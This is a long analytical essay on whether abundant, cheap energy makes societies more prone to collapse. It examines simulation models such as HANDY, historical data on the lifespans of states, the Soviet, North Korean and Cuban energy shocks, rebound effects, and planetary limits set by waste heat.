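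HANDY's better-known results involve an elite. In one run, extraction is at the best rate, and the elite is tiny at first but consumes 100 times as much per person as the commoners. The society looks stable until about year 500. The elite then grows large enough to drain the stored wealth, the commoners starve, and later the elite starves too, while nature recovers. Cheap energy plays no part in this collapse, and neither does complexity in any useful sense, because HANDY's elites don't solve problems or coordinate anyone. The run is closer to Kemp's view that inequality makes societies fragile than to Tainter's theory.

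Motesharrei and colleagues also ran their model with non-workers who receive the same income as workers, and suggest that these could be students, retired people, intellectuals or managers. Raising the number of non-workers per worker from 0.25 to 6 turned a full collapse into a stable society, because each person took less from nature on average. More non-workers can save the society in these runs because the danger comes from producing too much, whereas in the network of Schunck and colleagues, having too many people who don't produce destroys the society.

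HANDY also measures collapse by population, wealth and nature rather than by the loss of institutions, so it could count disasters like the Irish famine as collapses, which Tainter's definition does not.

### Fossil fuels as a stock, sunlight as a flow

The original HANDY model represents nature as a single resource. Karpovich's second version, HANDY2, covers the years 1700 to 2200 and separates energy into plant matter that regrows, fossil fuels that don't, and flows such as sunlight and wind that people can't use up. Removing or enlarging one kind at a time shows how much the model's results depend on whether abundant energy comes as a stock or as a flow.

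| Energy available | Peak population | Population in 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant matter only | 3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Plant matter and fossil fuels | 10.5 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Plant matter, fossil fuels and a limited flow of renewables | 10.5 billion | 4.5 billion |

In the model, the renewable flow is limited to 80 exajoules (EJ) a year, compared with about 200 EJ of usable energy from fossil fuels today. Fossil fuels raise the population far above what the other sources can support, and the population falls as those fuels run down. When Karpovich let the renewable flow grow to 360 EJ a year by 2200 and also reduced inequality, there was no collapse. Reducing inequality alone left about 6 billion people in 2200, so the larger flow was decisive.

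On these figures, fossil fuels make a fall much more likely. The societies that have them suffer an enormous loss of life or of births, yet still end with more people than the society that never had them. The comparison is rough because Karpovich assumed different birth rates in different runs and adjusted many values by hand to match the historical record. Also, the stock of fossil fuel in the model is roughly what people could burn while probably keeping global warming below 2.5 to 3°C, not everything in the ground, so running out partly means reaching a climate limit.

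### A model in which complex societies become safer

*The Ecosystems of Simple and Complex Societies* (Guzmán, Drobny and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2018) models many societies on a map of 10,000 cells, of which 4,900 form a fertile core. All begin as simple societies. When one grows beyond about 1,000 people, it nearly always splits in two, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reorganising as a complex society with peasants and warriors. Complex societies farm the core intensively, and their warriors take 30% of the harvest. Neighbours fight over land, and complex societies also take captives.

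If the peasants' income falls below a set level, the complex society breaks up into simple societies of one cell each. This is the only one of the four models in which collapse means a loss of complexity.

The simulations represent cheap energy as the productivity of intensive farming, or how much food the same land and labour yield. As productivity rises very slowly during each run, the simulations pass through three eras. In the first, complex societies appear occasionally and soon vanish. In the second, some expand by conquest but still collapse, sometimes many at once, because a bad harvest affects the whole core. In the third, mass collapses stop and complex societies come to dominate the core. Higher productivity thus leads to more complexity, consistent with premise 1, but to less collapse.

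The advantage more likely comes from larger populations and armies than from richer peasants. In the population equations that Guzmán and colleagues use, doubling productivity eventually makes an isolated population about ten times as large, and income per head then returns to its old level.

Schunck and colleagues give two reasons why their model's result differs so much from that of Guzmán and colleagues. In the Guzmán model, a society is either simple or complex, so it can't keep adding complexity until the returns turn negative. The number of warriors also depends on the harvest, so the ruling class can't outgrow its food supply for long, whereas the administrators in Schunck's network model keep multiplying as output falls. It may matter as much that farming in the Guzmán model never damages the soil or becomes less productive, so no society has to live through the loss of abundance.

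### The assumptions that decide the result

| Model | What stands for cheap energy | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Schunck and colleagues | Maximum resource | Less complexity, later collapse |
| Bardi and colleagues | Size of the stock, ease of extraction | Higher peak, same end |
| Motesharrei and colleagues | Ease of extraction | Overshoot, then collapse |
| Motesharrei and colleagues | Speed of regrowth | Larger stable population |
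| Guzmán and colleagues | Productivity of farming | More complexity, fewer mass collapses |

In the network model, a ratchet alone makes collapse certain in the long run, but extra energy still postpones it. Abundance does harm in the model only if needs rise with the energy supply and then don't fall when it does. Whether real societies behave this way depends on their particular commitments. For example, it is fairly easy for a government to stop building palaces but hard to shrink a city that depends on imported grain.

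Models most reliably turn abundance into overshoot when they assume that people draw on a stock they can exhaust. Easier extraction then works against the society because it speeds up both growth and depletion. Increasing the flow itself has the opposite effect in both the predator–prey equations and HANDY. Energy gain doesn't capture this difference, since an oil field and a wind farm could have the same EROI even though only the oil field depletes a stock.

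Population growth can make collapse more or less likely in these models. In HANDY, a surplus lets the population grow beyond what nature can feed, while in the model of Guzmán and colleagues, the population growth that a surplus allows makes states stronger. The outcome depends mainly on whether the extra people deplete their source of food. The network model has a fixed population, which is one reason extra energy protects it so well. Countries where births no longer rise with income are closer to the network model in this respect, though their consumption per person can still grow.

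None of these models contains the whole argument that cheap energy raises complexity, which then causes collapse. In the network model, complexity causes collapse, but cheap energy limits complexity. In the two-stock model and in HANDY, abundance leads to collapse, but complexity plays no part. The four-stock model comes closest because a larger resource supports a larger bureaucracy, but the bureaucracy becomes a burden only because the resource runs down.

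Premise 3 is also missing. The society in the network always picks the best-connected candidate, and its administrators never misunderstand the system they run. To test the full argument, a modeller would have to let complexity grow faster than people's ability to manage it, keep the energy supply high, and see whether the society still collapsed.

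## Whether energy-rich societies collapse more often

Premise 4 is that a society is more likely to collapse once its complexity exceeds its capacity to manage it. To test this historically, researchers would need data on how much energy many societies had, how complex they were, and when they collapsed. No existing dataset combines all three. The closest evidence comes from the lifespans of premodern states, radiocarbon records of ancient populations, and a few modern countries that suddenly lost energy supplies or income from energy.

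### How a state's risk changes with age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applies survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. This method calculates, for each age, what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. If that share rises with age rather than staying constant, states become more fragile as they get older.

The average lifespan of states can't show whether their risk of ending rises with age. Suppose 100 states each face a constant 0.5% risk of ending every year, while another 100 start with a 0.2% annual risk that climbs steadily to 0.8% over two centuries and then stays there.

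| Years since founding | Ageless states left | Ageing states left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78 | 87 |
| 100 | 61 | 70 |
| 200 | 37 | 37 |
| 300 | 22 | 17 |
| 400 | 14 | 7 |

The same number in each group reach their 200th year, but fewer of the ageing states end early and fewer last for 400 years.

The real data look more like the right-hand column. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by study co-author Luke Kemp, reports that the main dataset covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Their risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed high. The team found the same pattern in 291 societies from the Seshat databank, and again after removing dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. An earlier study had found a constant risk, but it covered only 42 empires.

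A state's yearly risk of collapse is roughly constant after age 200, and nothing special happens at that age, so the title of the Resilience blog post *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is misleading. By contrast, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100, while some states have lasted far longer than usual.

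Both ends of the curve may partly reflect which states are in the sample. The risk could level off even if every state kept growing more fragile with age, because the weakest would fall first and leave a sturdier group behind. The low risk among young states could come from the rules for inclusion. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that broke up when he died might therefore be missing, even though it would have counted as a state that ended very young. Such omissions could make the first few decades look too safe, but they are less likely to explain why the risk keeps rising for two centuries.

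The dataset's definition of an ending is a bigger problem for premise 4. Kemp notes that an entry can end with the loss of most institutions, a coup, or a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. In Tainter's account, that change added a new top level of government, so the dataset can record an increase in complexity as the end of a state. The dataset also leaves out the Maya, one of Tainter's three main cases, because their statehood or their dates were too uncertain.

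### What ageing implies about energy

A risk of collapse that rises with a state's age fits Tainter's theory, since diminishing returns should leave an old state with smaller reserves than a young one when a drought or an invasion comes. But Scheffer and colleagues list increasing complexity as just one of several possible mechanisms, along with environmental degradation, growing inequality and extractive institutions. Their data include how long each state lasted, but not what its officials cost or delivered.

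*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives another explanation for a span of about two centuries, one that doesn't involve diminishing returns. In its model of agrarian states, a state breaks down when its population has grown so much that there are no longer enough positions for its elite. The first states take about 500 years to reach this point, but their successors take only about 200 because they start with larger populations. About 30% of the simulated states end this way, including all the largest empires, and neighbours annex the rest.

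The lifespans are even weaker evidence about cheap energy, because Scheffer and colleagues did not measure energy. Their main sample also stops in 1800, before most countries had begun to burn much coal, so nearly all the states in it depended on farming. Seshat could support a rough test because it records both crop yields and dates. If abundance makes collapse more likely, states with high yields should end sooner than others of the same size and period. But crop yield per hectare is a poor measure of energy gain, so even a clear result would not settle the question.

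### Booms and the troubles that follow

Population records reach back further than states do. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from eight regions on six continents to look for periods of accelerating growth. They argue that larger populations cooperate more and invent better ways of getting food, which lets them grow faster still, until competition for resources slows them down. Their equation for the growth rate R of a population of size x is

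R = R_m − c·x − w/x

where R_m is the highest possible rate, c the strength of competition and w how much people need one another's help. With R_m = 0.5, c = 0.001 and w = 10, a population of 25 grows by about 8% in a generation, one of 100 by 35%, and one of 400 by 8% again. Growth stops at about 479.

Almost every wave of growth had this humped shape, among hunter-gatherers as well as farmers. The waves lasted 365 years on average. Lima and colleagues propose that the same process produced the population boom of the Industrial Revolution, with fossil fuels as a rich new source of energy. They also link the slowing phase to stagnation and sometimes collapse.

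The researchers argue for that last step but did not test it, because they fitted their equation only to periods of uninterrupted growth. In the example above, the population levels off. They also smoothed the records with a 200-year average, which hides shorter waves and may partly explain the typical length. They had no measure of energy, so a boom could reflect easier access to food, harder work or people moving in.

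A related paper, *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024), proposes that innovations in productive capacity drive long periods of growth, followed by recessions. This is closer to the claim about cheap energy, although the outcome is again population size rather than institutional complexity.

In *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size*, DeLong and Burger (2015) calculated an exponent that links energy use to population in modern countries with long records. If the exponent is 1, a population that grows by 10% uses 10% more energy, but if it is 0.5, the population uses only about 5% more, so each person has less. Over long periods energy use kept pace with population, but the exponent dropped sharply during social and political upheavals. Upheavals therefore tended to coincide with less energy per person. It is unclear which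 caused the other, since a war or revolution can close mines and factories, and a fuel shortage can start a revolt.

### Whether hard times make a population stronger

If abundance makes people careless, populations that often suffered setbacks should cope better than those that seldom did. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) found something like this in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. They identified 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, again from radiocarbon dates. They scored each one for resistance (how little the population fell) and resilience (how much of the loss it had regained by the end of the downturn).

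The typical downturn lasted about a century. At the median resilience score, a population had regained about 78% of what it lost. Where downturns were more frequent, populations fell less and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues conclude that food production made people more vulnerable, but that repeated exposure to downturns also made them more resilient.

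The study's measure of frequency weakens this result. It divides a downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's own length, so the fifth downturn in a region scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore count as frequent, and they also have less time to become deep. Some of the link between frequency and resistance could come from this formula alone. The study also left out regions with no reported downturns, so it would have missed any populations there that were resistant despite having little experience of downturns.

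Even if the result holds, it bears on cheap energy only indirectly, because farming did not necessarily bring a high energy gain. The more useful idea is that a society can lose its habits of coping when a rich supply spares it from small crises. Preventing small failures has a similar effect in Manheim's fragile world hypothesis.

The finding and the ageing of states can both be true, even though an old state has usually lived through more crises than a young one, because the two studies follow different things. A region's farmers can learn from each famine which crops survive and keep that knowledge through several changes of government, while each government may grow more rigid until it falls. According to Kemp's BBC article, Neolithic farmers in Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before their populations crashed.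 The Pueblo crises came around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average about two centuries apart.

### The Soviet Union and the price of oil

The Soviet Union broke up despite having an enormous supply of energy. When Saudi Arabia changed its oil policy in 1985, the Soviet Union was the world's largest oil producer, at almost 12 million barrels a day, according to an article excerpted by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists. The price of oil fell from about $25 a barrel to less than $10 within months, so the country lost money even though it still had fuel.

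*The Soviet Collapse*, a lecture published in 2007 by Yegor Gaidar, an economist who had been acting prime minister of Russia in the early 1990s, traces the end of the Soviet state to that change of policy. In his account, the trouble began with grain. Stalin's seizure of peasant land ruined Soviet farming, and the state's grain purchases stayed at about 65 million tons a year from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, although the cities had gained 80 million people. In 1963 the government spent a third of its gold reserves on foreign grain.

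Revenue from Siberian oil then paid for the imports. Production in Western Siberia rose twelvefold between 1970 and 1982. By 1975 new wells were yielding less, so the industry had to invest much more to get the same output, which suggests its energy gain was falling. High world prices hid the problem for another decade. After 1985 the country lost about $20 billion a year.

Gaidar describes three ways in which the leadership could have adjusted:

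- It could have stopped bartering oil and gas with its Eastern European allies and demanded hard currency, which would have meant giving up control of them.
- It could have cut food imports by $20 billion, which would have brought back rationing at wartime levels.
- It could have shrunk the arms industry, on which many cities depended entirely.

The Soviet Union chose to borrow instead. By 1989 it was trying to get 300 banks to make a large loan together, but only five agreed. Mikhail Gorbachev then needed about $100 billion from Western governments, equal to five years of the lost oil income. Those governments would not lend to a state that used force to hold its empire together. In November 1991 the foreign trade bank reported that the state had no money left.

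This history fits two versions of the claim. In one, a government takes on commitments it cannot easily drop, as the Soviet government did with the army, the subsidised allies and the war in Afghanistan, which Gaidar says it began with its extra oil revenue. In the other, oil postpones a crisis that has other causes, as it did with the food supply, since the grain shortage was older than the Siberian oil boom. The history gives little support to the direct version, in which society becomes too complex to coordinate while energy is still cheap. Soviet planning may well have been unmanageable, but in Gaidar's account the crisis came when the income fell.

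Low oil prices also can't fully explain the Soviet collapse. Norway, Mexico and Saudi Arabia sold oil at the same low prices, and all three states survived. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* calls the oil explanation misleading but politically useful in Russia. The price fall explains when the Soviet Union collapsed better than it explains why the Soviet government, unlike those of other exporters, had no acceptable way to adjust.

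The Soviet Union's breakup only partly fits Tainter's definition of collapse. The top level of government disappeared within months, which is rapid, but the fifteen republics kept their ministries, courts and borders. Alexander's empire similarly broke up into its major parts.

### North Korea and Cuba without Soviet fuel

The end of Soviet support caused a physical shortage of energy in two other countries. In *Global energy crunch*, Friedrichs (2010) compared them to find out how societies might respond to a lasting decline in oil production.

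In 1990 North Korea used about twice as much energy per person as China. It had invested heavily in coal and hydropower to be self-reliant, but it had no proven oil reserves. Russia stopped subsidised exports in 1991, and by 1993 its total exports to North Korea had fallen by 90%. The resulting oil shortage left tractors idle and kept coal from reaching power stations and fertiliser plants. As electricity ran short, irrigation pumps and electric trains worked only intermittently, which reduced coal deliveries further. Fertiliser use fell by more than 80% between 1989 and 1998, and harvests of rice and maize fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998. Floods and droughts also contributed to the famine of 1995 to 1998, which killed an estimated 600,000 to 1 million people.

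Cuba's loss was about as large. The CIA estimated that fuel imports fell by 71% between 1989 and 1993, although by the most conservative figures, petroleum and electricity use fell 20% by 1992. Factories stopped, power cuts became routine, and the average diet fell well below basic needs. But there was no mass starvation, which Friedrichs attributes to strong social networks and to a government that encouraged people to grow food without industrial methods.

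| Country | What it lost | Hunger | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About $20 billion a year in oil income | Severe shortages, no famine | Ended in 1991 |
| North Korea | 90% of imports from Russia | 3–5% of the population died | Survived |
| Cuba | Up to 71% of fuel imports | Poor diets, no mass starvation | Survived |

The Soviet government fell while the country still had plenty of oil, whereas the governments of the two countries that ran short of fuel survived. The size of an energy loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a state will fall. North Korea's rulers reserved most of the remaining fuel for the army and let other people bear the shortage. Friedrichs notes that this worked by the regime's own standards, since it preserved the privileges of the elite. The Soviet leaders would not impose wartime rationing, and by 1989 they needed loans from governments that objected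 to repression.

Institutions thus affected the survival of governments and of people in different ways. A government's survival depended partly on its control over food, fuel and soldiers, while people's survival depended partly on local networks and freedom to improvise. A study that counts only fallen states would rate North Korea and Cuba as equally successful because both governments survived.

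The comparison has limits. Cuba can grow food all year, while North Korea has cold winters and little good farmland, so some of the difference in hunger may not be due to institutions. Both countries had also received their energy as a political favour. Losing a patron differs from using up a coalfield because the loss comes suddenly, without the rising prices that would warn people to prepare.

A third response was to seize energy from others. In the late 1930s Japan imported about 90% of its oil, most of it from California. Friedrichs argues that fear of losing this supply hardened Japan's policy of conquest. When the United States imposed a full embargo in July 1941, Japan decided to take the oilfields of the East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor to protect its advance. The war largely caused the shortage it was meant to prevent, and it ended in 1945 with the military defeat of Japan's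 empire.

### Wealth as a target

Abundance can also endanger a society of any complexity by attracting attackers. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (Jones, 2021) starts from a game between two societies with different amounts of surplus. Each divides its surplus between producing goods and fighting. They then split their combined output in proportion to how much surplus each put into fighting. The table shows the outcome when the richer society has a surplus of 10 and each society chooses its best response to the other.

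| Neighbour's surplus | Each side's fighting effort | Rich society's income | Neighbour's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rich society does worst against a neighbour with a third of its surplus. Maintaining soldiers takes surplus away from productive use, while the poorer neighbour gains more by raiding than by working. In a version with many societies, contact with a rich centre produces well-armed peoples around its edge, and their raids cause a long decline in complexity. Jones applies this to Europe between AD 1 and 1200.

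The danger in this model comes from the gap between neighbours, but extra surplus still helps the society that has it. If the rich society's surplus doubles to 20 and its neighbour's stays at 5, the rich society's income rises from 3.75 to about 7.6 under the same rules. The neighbour's income also rises, to about 6.2, which might pay for a larger army later. Jones doesn't think the model applies to the modern world, because military power now depends much more on wealth.

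Kemp argues that the main threat to a society comes from within. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he calls states "Goliaths", large hierarchies that live by exploiting people, and says they grew around lootable resources, such as grain, which the powerful can easily see, store and steal. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, the metaphor means that the features that make a Goliath look strong, such as autocracy, also make it vulnerable. *The People's History of Collapse*, an essay on the book, concludes that inequality makes societies more fragile, while democratic participation makes them more resilient.

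On this account, an energy source's effect on a society depends on who can control it. A ruler can seize an oilfield or a granary with a few soldiers, but sunlight falling on a million roofs is harder to seize. Two equally cheap sources could therefore have opposite effects. Mayshar and colleagues' results on cereals support this account's explanation of how hierarchy began, but its claim about collapse is harder to reconcile with the 1990s. North Korea was extremely autocratic and lost a large part of its energy supply, yet its government outlived the Soviet one. Inequality predicts fairly well who died in the famine there, but it doesn't predict whether the state would fall.

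### Doubts about energy and about collapse

The energy historian Vaclav Smil rejects energy determinism, the view that a society's energy supply determines its history. In *Energy and Civilization* (2017), he argues that energy limits what people can do but doesn't determine what they will do, and that many empires rose and declined without much change in their energy sources. Nearly all premodern states ran on muscle, wood, wind and water, so a change of fuel can't explain why one lasted 50 years and another 500. His argument is weaker against explanations based on energy gain, which can fall while the source stays the same, as when farmers exhaust their soil or miners have to dig deeper. But it does imply that anyone who names energy as the main cause of a collapse should have measurements to support the claim.

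Other critics doubt that the cases were collapses. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a set of replies mainly to Jared Diamond. Its contributors argue that ancient peoples more often adapted, moved or reorganised than vanished. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. This is a good answer to stories of whole civilisations disappearing, but it doesn't refute Tainter, who defines collapse as a loss of political complexity, which a people can survive. The argument matters more for the radiocarbon studies, in which a move to another region can look like a fall in population.

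A harder challenge comes from *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), in which the geographer and archaeologist Karl Butzer examined five Old World cases and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. In his account, political simplification was often part of the decline, because it weakened traditional authority and gave more power to the military. Tainter credits much the same change with saving Byzantium. If simplification can be part of either a rescue or a breakdown, historians can tell which it was only from the outcome.

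A dataset that counts coups as collapses exaggerates the number of collapses, and it may also distort the comparison between energy-rich and energy-poor states. The dataset could still show which end more often if both had the same mix of coups and true collapses, but they may not. An energy-rich state has more for a usurper to take over, so it may be more likely to change rulers with its government offices intact, while an energy-poor one may fall apart. Kemp plans to separate true collapses from changes of ruler in later versions of his dataset.

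## Whether far more energy would make a civilisation safer

The Soviet Union, North Korea and Cuba all lost energy or the income from it. The opposite change is harder to study, because few societies have suddenly gained much more energy. Suppose a new technology supplied clean energy at a tenth of today's price to a country that spends 8% of its income on energy. The effect would depend first on how much more energy people used, a response economists measure as a price elasticity. At an elasticity of −0.5, use varies with the price to the power −0.5, so cutting the price to a tenth would raise use to about 3.2 times its current level.

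| Response to the lower price | Energy use | Share of income spent on energy | Share if the old price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.8% | 8% |
| Elasticity of −0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.5% | 25% |
| Elasticity of −1 | 10 times | 8% | 80% |

The table keeps income constant. In the middle row, the country saves 5.5% of its income a year, which could pay for flood defences, hospitals or a larger army. Supporters of abundance emphasise this saving. Critics worry about what people would do with three times as much energy, even if the supply never failed. The last column shows the danger described by the commitments version of the claim. A country that had built its cities and industries around the new price would need a quarter of its income to keep them running if the old price returned.

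### Warnings from the 1970s

The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich thought that too much energy, even clean energy, harms a society. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he wrote that "high quanta of energy degrade social relations". His main example was the car. Illich estimated that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year driving, parking and earning the money for his car, and travelled about 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles for each hour spent. Shops and workplaces had also moved further apart, so people without cars could reach less than before. He argued that above about 15 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a bicycle, faster travel for some people takes time and space from others.

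If energy cost a tenth as much, drivers would work fewer hours to pay for fuel, but they would still have to travel as far to the shops. Still, Illich's threshold is a limit on speed more than on energy, since a full electric train travels far above it while using little energy per passenger. He also described the damage as inequality and dependence on experts, not collapse. That damage would make collapse more likely only if unequal societies are more fragile, as Kemp argues.

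The American biologist Paul Ehrlich, writing on nuclear power for the Federation of American Scientists in 1975, compared supplying society with cheap, abundant energy to "giving an idiot child a machine gun". He expected people to use it to pave and exploit the whole planet. The energy analyst Amory Lovins told *Mother Earth News* in 1977 that discovering a clean, cheap and abundant source would be "little short of disastrous", because of what people would do with it. He preferred sources that would meet people's needs without giving them enough concentrated energy to do great harm to the earth or to each other.

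Both warnings differ from the argument about complexity, because a society could clear its forests with electric bulldozers even if its institutions stayed simple and its officials understood what was happening. Clean energy would not prevent this, since it removes the pollution from producing energy but not the damage from using it. But people could also use the energy to reduce damage, for example by recycling materials they would otherwise mine. Ehrlich and Lovins were predicting how people would choose to use it, which does not depend on the amount of energy alone.

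### The rebound effect

People use more of an energy service, such as a warm room or a journey, when it becomes cheaper. Better technology therefore usually saves less energy than engineers calculate, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a new boiler halves the fuel needed for each unit of heat, and the household's demand for heat has an elasticity of −0.5. The household then uses 41% more heat, and its fuel use falls by 29% instead of 50%. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that is lost, in this case 41%. A rebound above 100% would mean that total energy use rose, as Jevons expected for coal.

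The household will also spend the money it saves on other things, which take energy to produce. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed estimates for whole economies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. The estimate is rough because the studies used very different methods, but it suggests that efficiency alone will reduce energy use by much less than many plans assume.

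In the thought experiment, energy itself becomes cheaper, so there is no expected saving to offset, and all of the extra use adds to the total. This isn't necessarily harmful, because a family that heats its home properly for the first time is better off. The effect on safety depends mainly on whether people come to rely on the extra energy or could give it up in an emergency.

### Energy in reserve

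In 1988 Tainter wanted research on new energy sources to have the highest priority, even if other parts of the economy had to give up resources for it. He saw the rivalry between modern states as a temporary protection from collapse. It forced them to keep putting resources into complexity despite poor returns, which gave them time to find a new energy source.

Cheap energy could help a society through a crisis such as a drought. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and growing a kilogram of wheat takes roughly a cubic metre of water. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that water costs 35 cents, which is more than a kilogram of wheat usually sells for. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, it costs 3.5 cents, so farmers near the coast could keep growing grain through a drought that would otherwise ruin them.

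The engineer Austin Vernon and the economist Eli Dourado similarly argue in *Energy Superabundance* (2022) that much cheaper energy would transform transport, water supply, farming and manufacturing, and make it easier to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their argument is mainly about prosperity, but several of these uses would also relieve shortages that have contributed to past crises.

Cheap energy is a reserve only if people can redirect it quickly. Desalination plants, pipes, power lines and engineers must be in place before a drought, and most of the equipment would stand idle in wet years. If farmers used the equipment every year to settle the desert, they would have no spare capacity, and a power failure would threaten them more than the old droughts did. The Soviet Union similarly came to depend on oil income to buy grain.

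Extra consumption can also act as a reserve. If a country's energy use triples after the price falls, and a third of the new total heats swimming pools, the country can stop heating them and free as much energy as it used before. It would not have this flexibility if the same energy pumped drinking water. A high rebound is therefore more dangerous when the extra energy goes to necessities rather than luxuries.

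### Using less by choice

Samuel Alexander, an Australian writer on degrowth, proposed the opposite policy in *Voluntary simplification as an alternative to collapse* (2014). He accepts much of Tainter's theory but thinks rich societies could choose to consume less before a shortage forced them to. This would free resources for serious problems, and some problems would disappear along with the consumption that caused them. A town where people drive less, for example, needs fewer traffic police and less road repair.

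Tainter's doubt that conservation can last applies here too. Suppose a society cuts its energy use from 100 units a year to 70. If a new problem that takes 6 units a year to solve arises every decade, its energy use will be back at 100 after fifty years. Alexander could answer that fifty years is a useful delay, and that people can decide some problems are not worth solving. But a country that disarms and closes ministries while its neighbours do not may lose its independence, so the option is safest for countries with friendly neighbours or for many countries acting together.

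Using less energy is also different from having simpler institutions. A government that rations fuel reduces consumption, but rationing requires inspectors, permits and courts. Byzantium both used less energy and simplified its institutions by paying its soldiers mostly in land. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies Tainter's theory to computing. It argues that digital systems create complexity that is hard to reverse, and that simplification from the bottom up has a better chance of reducing it.

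### From countries to planets

Tainter expected any future collapse to be global. Some astronomers have asked how energy affects the survival of a civilisation that covers a whole planet. They often start from a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they use.

| Type | Usual definition | Power in watts | Compared with world energy use in 2024 |
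|---|---|---|---|
| I | All the sunlight that reaches a planet | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,600 times |
| II | The whole output of a star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion times |
| III | The output of a galaxy | About 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ times |

Kardashev's own figure for Type I was much lower. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) gives it as 4 × 10¹² watts, which was Kardashev's estimate of humanity's energy use at the time. Humanity passed that level long ago and now uses about five times as much. A Type II civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere.

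The Kardashev scale doesn't measure how safe a civilisation is. Two civilisations of the same type could have very different reserves, institutions and weapons. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) treats the scale as an upper limit on how much starlight a civilisation could use within a given region of space. It compares this limit with ten scenarios for the Earth in 1,000 years' time, and all ten fall below it, including those in which people have spread beyond the Earth. The paper concludes that expansion and energy use may not be as closely linked as Kardashev assumed.

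### How waste heat limits growth

Even clean energy eventually warms the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases. They calculate the warming as

ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q / S(1 − A))^(1/4) − 1]

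where T₀ is the original surface temperature, Q the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of the sunlight and A the share of it that the planet reflects. The table applies their formula to the Earth, with T₀ = 288 kelvin, S = 1,361 watts per square metre and A = 0.3.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming from waste heat | Years to get there at 1% growth | At 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
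| 10 times | 0.1°C | 231 | 116 |
| 100 times | 1.2°C | 463 | 233 |
| 1,000 times | 11°C | 694 | 349 |

A tenfold increase, the largest in the thought experiment, would therefore cause very little direct warming. But Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use kept growing by around 1% a year. Their model is simple and may understate the warming. It gives 0.36°C for the United States and western Europe in 2100, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

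Better technology delays the problem without removing it. If engineers cut waste heat per unit of energy by 90%, growth in energy use of 1% a year would cancel the improvement in 231 years.

Solar panels add heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If a panel reflects 10% of the light and the ground beneath it reflected 30%, the panel adds about 0.22 units of heat for every unit it absorbs. A panel that turns a fifth of the absorbed light into electricity therefore adds about 1.1 units of heat per unit of electricity, while a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds about 3. Heat therefore limits solar power too, but at a higher output than nuclear power.

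### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest that growth could destroy a civilisation even without overheating its planet. They start from a 2007 study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which found that wages, patents and crime all rise faster than population. Many of these quantities grow roughly in proportion to N^1.2, where N is the city's population. A city twice as large therefore has about 2.3 times as many patents, or 15% more per person. Growth with an exponent above 1 is called superlinear.

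Bettencourt and colleagues used this pattern in an equation for a city's growth:

Change in N = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

Here Y₀N^β is the amount of resources the city obtains, R is the amount needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is 1, the population can grow exponentially but always stays finite. If β is greater than 1 and the city is large enough to grow, the equation gives an infinite population in a finite time, which is called a singularity. A real city would run out of resources before then. An innovation can put it on a new path, but if β stays above 1, that path leads to another singularity. The time to the next singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β = 1.2, a city ten times as large has only 63% as long to find its next innovation.

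In this model, a new energy source helps little. Suppose a civilisation reaches the limit of its energy supply 100 years before the singularity. If maintenance is ignored, enough energy for ten times the population would delay that limit by 37 years, and enough for a hundred times the population would delay it by 60. No supply, however large, could delay it by more than 100 years. Wong and Bartlett therefore think innovations matter only if they change the growth equation.

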